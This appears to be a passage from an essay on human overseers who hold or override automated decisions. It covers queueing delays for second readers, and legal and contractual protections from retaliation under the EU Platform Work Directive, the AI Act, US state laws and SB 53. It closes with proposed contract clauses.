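Second readers can become overloaded quite suddenly. Suppose that one reader takes four minutes on average to settle a hold, and that holds arrive at random. If the reader is busy for a share ρ of the time, a standard queueing formula gives

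average minutes from hold to answer = 4 / (1 − ρ)

| Holds per hour | Share of time the reader is busy | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 7 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 60 minutes |

Going from 12 holds an hour to 14 triples the wait. If six cases an hour are held, mixing in as many ordinary ones to hide which is which raises the wait from 7 minutes to 20. A reader with an hour's backlog will be tempted to release cases after a glance, so the deputy should step in well before then, perhaps when three holds are waiting. The software should never clear a backlog by releasing the oldest holds.

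Some overseers will press the button to get rid of tedious work. An auditor may notice that one person's holds cluster on long files or in the last half hour of a shift, or that they hold clean test cases as often as ones with planted errors. The best deterrent is to leave the case with the overseer, who writes a short note while the second reader is working. A note such as "The dose looks high, but I can't say why" is enough. The note comes after the hold, so it does not delay the pause, but people who know they will have to write one may still press the button less often.

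The button can also become a formality. If second readers release nearly every case, overseers may conclude that pressing the button is pointless. The readers may be right to release those cases, or they may have stopped checking carefully. To find out, the organisation can plant errors among the held cases and count how many the second readers catch.

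## Protecting in law and contract the people who object

A hold stops an action for a few minutes, but the overseer who pressed the button keeps working for the same managers. If someone loses a bonus or a job for pressing it, colleagues will notice and press it less. Laws and employment contracts can prevent such retaliation, but most existing rules give overseers only part of the protection they need.

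### Authority, immunity and reporting

An overseer needs authority to override the system, immunity from punishment for using it, and protection from retaliation for reporting a danger to someone outside the chain of command, such as a regulator.

Authority would have let Adam Hart hold back the fluids until a doctor had examined the woman. Immunity would have meant the hospital could not discipline him for it, even if she turned out to need the fluids. Reporting protection would have let him tell a state inspector that the protocol was dangerous for dialysis patients, though by then this patient would have had her fluids. Authority is also weak without immunity. UC Davis said its nurses could use their own judgement about a sepsis alert, but Melissa Beebe expected discipline if she was wrong.

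### Platform companies in the EU

Article 10(2) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, gives people who oversee automated decisions both authority and protection. The directive applies to companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, which use software to hand out work, set pay and suspend accounts. These companies must assign enough people to oversee those decisions, with the training and authority to override them. The overseers get "protection from dismissal or its equivalent, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment" for doing this job.

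That wording does not require the override to be correct. It also seems to cover hesitation, since questioning a decision is part of overseeing it. "Other adverse treatment" is probably broad enough to include a lost bonus or a forced medical examination, although the article lists neither. It also does not specify who has to prove the reason for the treatment.

The article protects a small group of people. A typical member would be an employee who checks whether the software was right to suspend a driver for suspected fraud. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. If European platforms make mistakes at a similar rate, an overseer who doubts a suspension will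 often be right.

Nurses and insurance reviewers are outside Article 10(2) because they don't oversee a platform's decisions about its workers. People who rate AI answers through an online task platform do gain rights as workers under the directive. *The Platform Work Directive* (Wray, 2026), a guide for trade unions, confirms that it covers this kind of small online task. But Article 10(2) probably doesn't protect a rater's rejection of a chatbot's answer, because rating answers is the work the platform sells, not oversight of how the platform treats people.

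Wray wants governments to extend the directive's rights over management software to all workers. That could help a hospital employee who overrides a shift-scheduling program, but it would not help a nurse who overrides a sepsis alert, because the alert concerns a patient.

A directive generally doesn't bind a private company until national law puts it into effect. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that only four of the 27 member states met the 2 December 2026 deadline for doing so: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

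The EU's Court of Justice can fine states that implement directives late. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for delay over a different directive, on whistleblower protection. But a fine does not give an overseer in a late state any rights, and meeting the deadline does not guarantee a good law. Unions warn that some countries plan to weaken existing labour laws as they implement the directive, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. An overseer in Italy or Estonia still needs to check how the national law words the protection from dismissal.

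### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act covers far more workplaces but gives overseers less protection. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

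Neither article mentions dismissal, discipline or any other reprisal. A lawyer could argue that an employer who punishes overrides has not really given anyone authority, and that "support" must at least exclude punishment. This is a sensible reading, but an overseer would be unwise to rely on it. Article 26 leaves employers free to organise their own resources when they put oversight in place. The EU also explicitly protected overseers in the Platform Work Directive the same year it adopted the AI Act, so a court may hesitate to read the same protection into an article that doesn't mention it.

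Article 14 is also hard to enforce. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that it requires a real ability to override, but a regulator can observe only procedure, such as whether the organisation appointed and trained someone. Bauer runs a compliance firm and has an interest in the problem, but the point is sound, since checklist audits have the same weakness. Even if a regulator acted against the employer, that alone would not get a dismissed overseer their job back.

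These duties are also not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, they now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, they start on 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. The later date would probably apply to a sepsis alert that counts as a medical device.

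Systems already on the market or in use when the duties start are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company that installs a recruitment tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without any duty under Article 26 to give its overseers authority, as long as the tool's design doesn't change significantly.

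### Reporting to a European regulator

Protection for reporting came sooner. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. According to the Commission, quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*, protection from retaliation starts on 2 August 2026.

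The whistleblower directive protects overseers better than the Platform Work Directive in two ways. Once someone shows that they made a report and then suffered a detriment, the employer has to prove that it had good grounds for its action. The directive also lists "psychiatric or medical referrals" as a forbidden form of retaliation, so someone in Karlene Petitt's position could challenge the referral itself.

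However, the directive protects people who report a breach of the law, so it doesn't cover an overseer who only overrides the system. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act don't apply until December 2027, so a company that ignores its overseers before then isn't breaching them. An overseer who reports such a company now may have no protection through the AI Act, unless the company is also breaking a rule already in force, such as the ban on inferring employees' emotions. Other EU laws, such as those on product safety or data protection, may provide some protection.

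After that date, a written objection could have more force. Article 26 will require an organisation that has reason to think a system presents a serious risk to suspend it and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. An overseer's dated note may give the organisation that reason. If managers read the note and keep using the system, an overseer who goes to the regulator would have a good case that their report concerns a breach.

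The Commission's AI Office also runs an anonymous online inbox. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, it is for people with a professional connection to the suppliers that the office supervises, mainly developers of general-purpose models. A nurse would normally have to go to a national authority instead. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people who use the inbox should get feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. That may be acceptable for reports about a badly designed system, but it is too slow to stop an action planned for the same day.

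### Nurses and insurance reviewers in the United States

Most American employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. Union contracts usually require just cause instead, and an arbitrator can reverse a dismissal that lacks it. That general clause may protect a nurse who overrides an alert better than a clause about technology would. Beebe's contractual right to a formal discussion of the BioButton did not include a right to override it.

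State laws older than the current systems give some further protection, although it is an inference that they apply to AI alerts. In Texas, a nurse who believes that an instruction would violate a duty to a patient can invoke what nurses call "safe harbor" and ask a committee of nurses to rule on it. The employer may not punish the nurse for asking in good faith. But the nurse may carry out the instruction while the committee considers it, so the rule can protect the nurse's licence without protecting the patient.

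California forbids hospitals from retaliating against staff who complain about the quality of care, whether to the hospital or to a public body. If a hospital knows about a complaint and acts against the person within 120 days, the law presumes retaliation unless the hospital shows otherwise. The law protects the complaint but may not protect the override that led to it.

Since January 2025, California has also required a physician or another qualified professional, rather than software, to decide whether a health plan may refuse care as medically unnecessary. The law gives insurance reviewers authority, but it does not forbid a target like naviHealth's or a queue that leaves them only seconds for each file. National Nurses United's demand goes further than any of these laws because it would protect the act of overriding.

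### Staff at AI companies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who work on the most powerful models if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

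Under its strict rule on proof, if the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The law does not protect many people whose doubts are worth hearing. A contractor who rates answers is not a covered employee. A safety researcher who thinks a model's medical advice could harm a dozen people is not protected unless the company is also breaking the law, because that harm is below the threshold. An employee who stops a training run because of a strange log entry is not protected either, because they have not reported anything yet.

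The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover contractors and has no threshold of 50 people. It would protect reports of substantial and specific dangers to public safety, public health or national security. Like SB 53, it would protect disclosures but not decisions to stop work.

Companies' own policies have a mixed history. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice and later promised in a published policy not to retaliate for concerns raised in good faith. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the policy, and said it would not use agreements that discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Such promises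 are useful, but a company can rewrite its own policy. Under the safety frameworks both companies had in 2025, researchers could raise concerns, but executives made the final decisions about whether to deploy a model.

| Rule | Authority to override | Immunity for overriding | Protection for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10(2) | Yes | Yes | Not in this article |
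| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, from December 2027 at the earliest | Not stated | No |
| EU whistleblower directive | No | No | Yes, for breaches of the law |
| Texas safe harbor | No, only a review | For asking in good faith | No |
| California's hospital law | No | Not directly | Yes, including complaints to the hospital |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Yes, for breaches of the law and catastrophic risks |

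### Clauses for a contract

An employer can fill the gaps in its own contracts without waiting for a legislature. The clauses below are a starting point for a lawyer, and nobody has tested them as a set.

1. **Authority.** You may hold any output or action that we have asked you to check. You may also override it, unless the law reserves that decision for someone else, in which case it waits until that person has decided.
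2. **Good faith.** A hold or override in good faith is not misconduct, even if the system turns out to be right. Good faith means that you honestly had a doubt and can say roughly what it was about.
3. **Proof.** If we dismiss, discipline or demote you, or cut your pay, within 120 days of an objection, we must show that we would have done the same had you not objected.
4. **Fitness.** If anyone proposes a medical examination or compulsory leave for you within 120 days of an objection, a reviewer from outside the organisation, acceptable to staff representatives, must first approve the reasons. If there is immediate danger, we may take you off duty on full pay, and the reviewer will decide within two working days.
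5. **Reporting.** You may report a danger to a public authority without telling us first. No agreement you have signed with us prevents this.

The 120-day period comes from California's hospital law. In Petitt's case, Graham suggested an examination six days after her November email about safety, but the formal referral came 135 days after that email. If the clause counted only up to the formal referral, and Petitt had not sent her long report in the meantime, the referral would have escaped review. The fitness clause therefore applies as soon as someone proposes an examination, and the period should start again with each new objection.

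The outside review has to be quick because courts are slow. Petitt waited more than four years for a ruling and more than six for a settlement. A reviewer who had seen Graham's email in the first week could have asked why a request for a safety meeting was a reason to involve a psychiatrist.

The clauses belong in the employment contract or a collective agreement rather than a staff handbook, which the employer can usually change on its own. They should cover agency staff and contractors too, because ending a contract early can silence someone as effectively as dismissal.

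### Poor performers

Managers can reasonably argue that these clauses will protect people who are bad at their work. A reviewer who expects to lose their job could start filing objections to get 120 days of protection, and one who objects every week would always be protected. An employer with poor records may also fail to prove an honest reason for a dismissal.

Under these clauses, an employer can still act on poor work, but it must show evidence that doesn't depend on the objection. It can do this easily if a manager began a documented performance review in March and the objections started in April. An employer can also move a reviewer who does badly on a long test with planted errors and clean cases, as long as it set the pass mark in advance and applies it to everyone. Calling an override "not misconduct" rules out punishment for one honest mistake, but the employer doesn't have to keep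 a reviewer who can't tell good outputs from bad. The good-faith clause doesn't cover a person who holds files just to avoid reading them, because that person has no real doubt to describe.

Some poor performers will still keep their jobs for longer, and the earlier worked example gives an idea of the cost. The competent reviewer's misses and checks together cost 42,200 in that example. A reviewer who hesitates equally often but at random would cost about 91,200, or 49,000 more. If the competent reviewer became afraid and approved everything, the cost would rise by 57,800.

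On those figures, the protection does at least as much good as harm if it keeps 17 competent reviewers speaking up for every 20 poor ones it shelters. Nobody has measured the real ratio, and where errors are rare or do little harm, the employer could be right to object. But an employer that runs tests can at least identify the poor reviewers, whereas reviewers who are afraid to object are harder to spot because their records show only agreement with the system.
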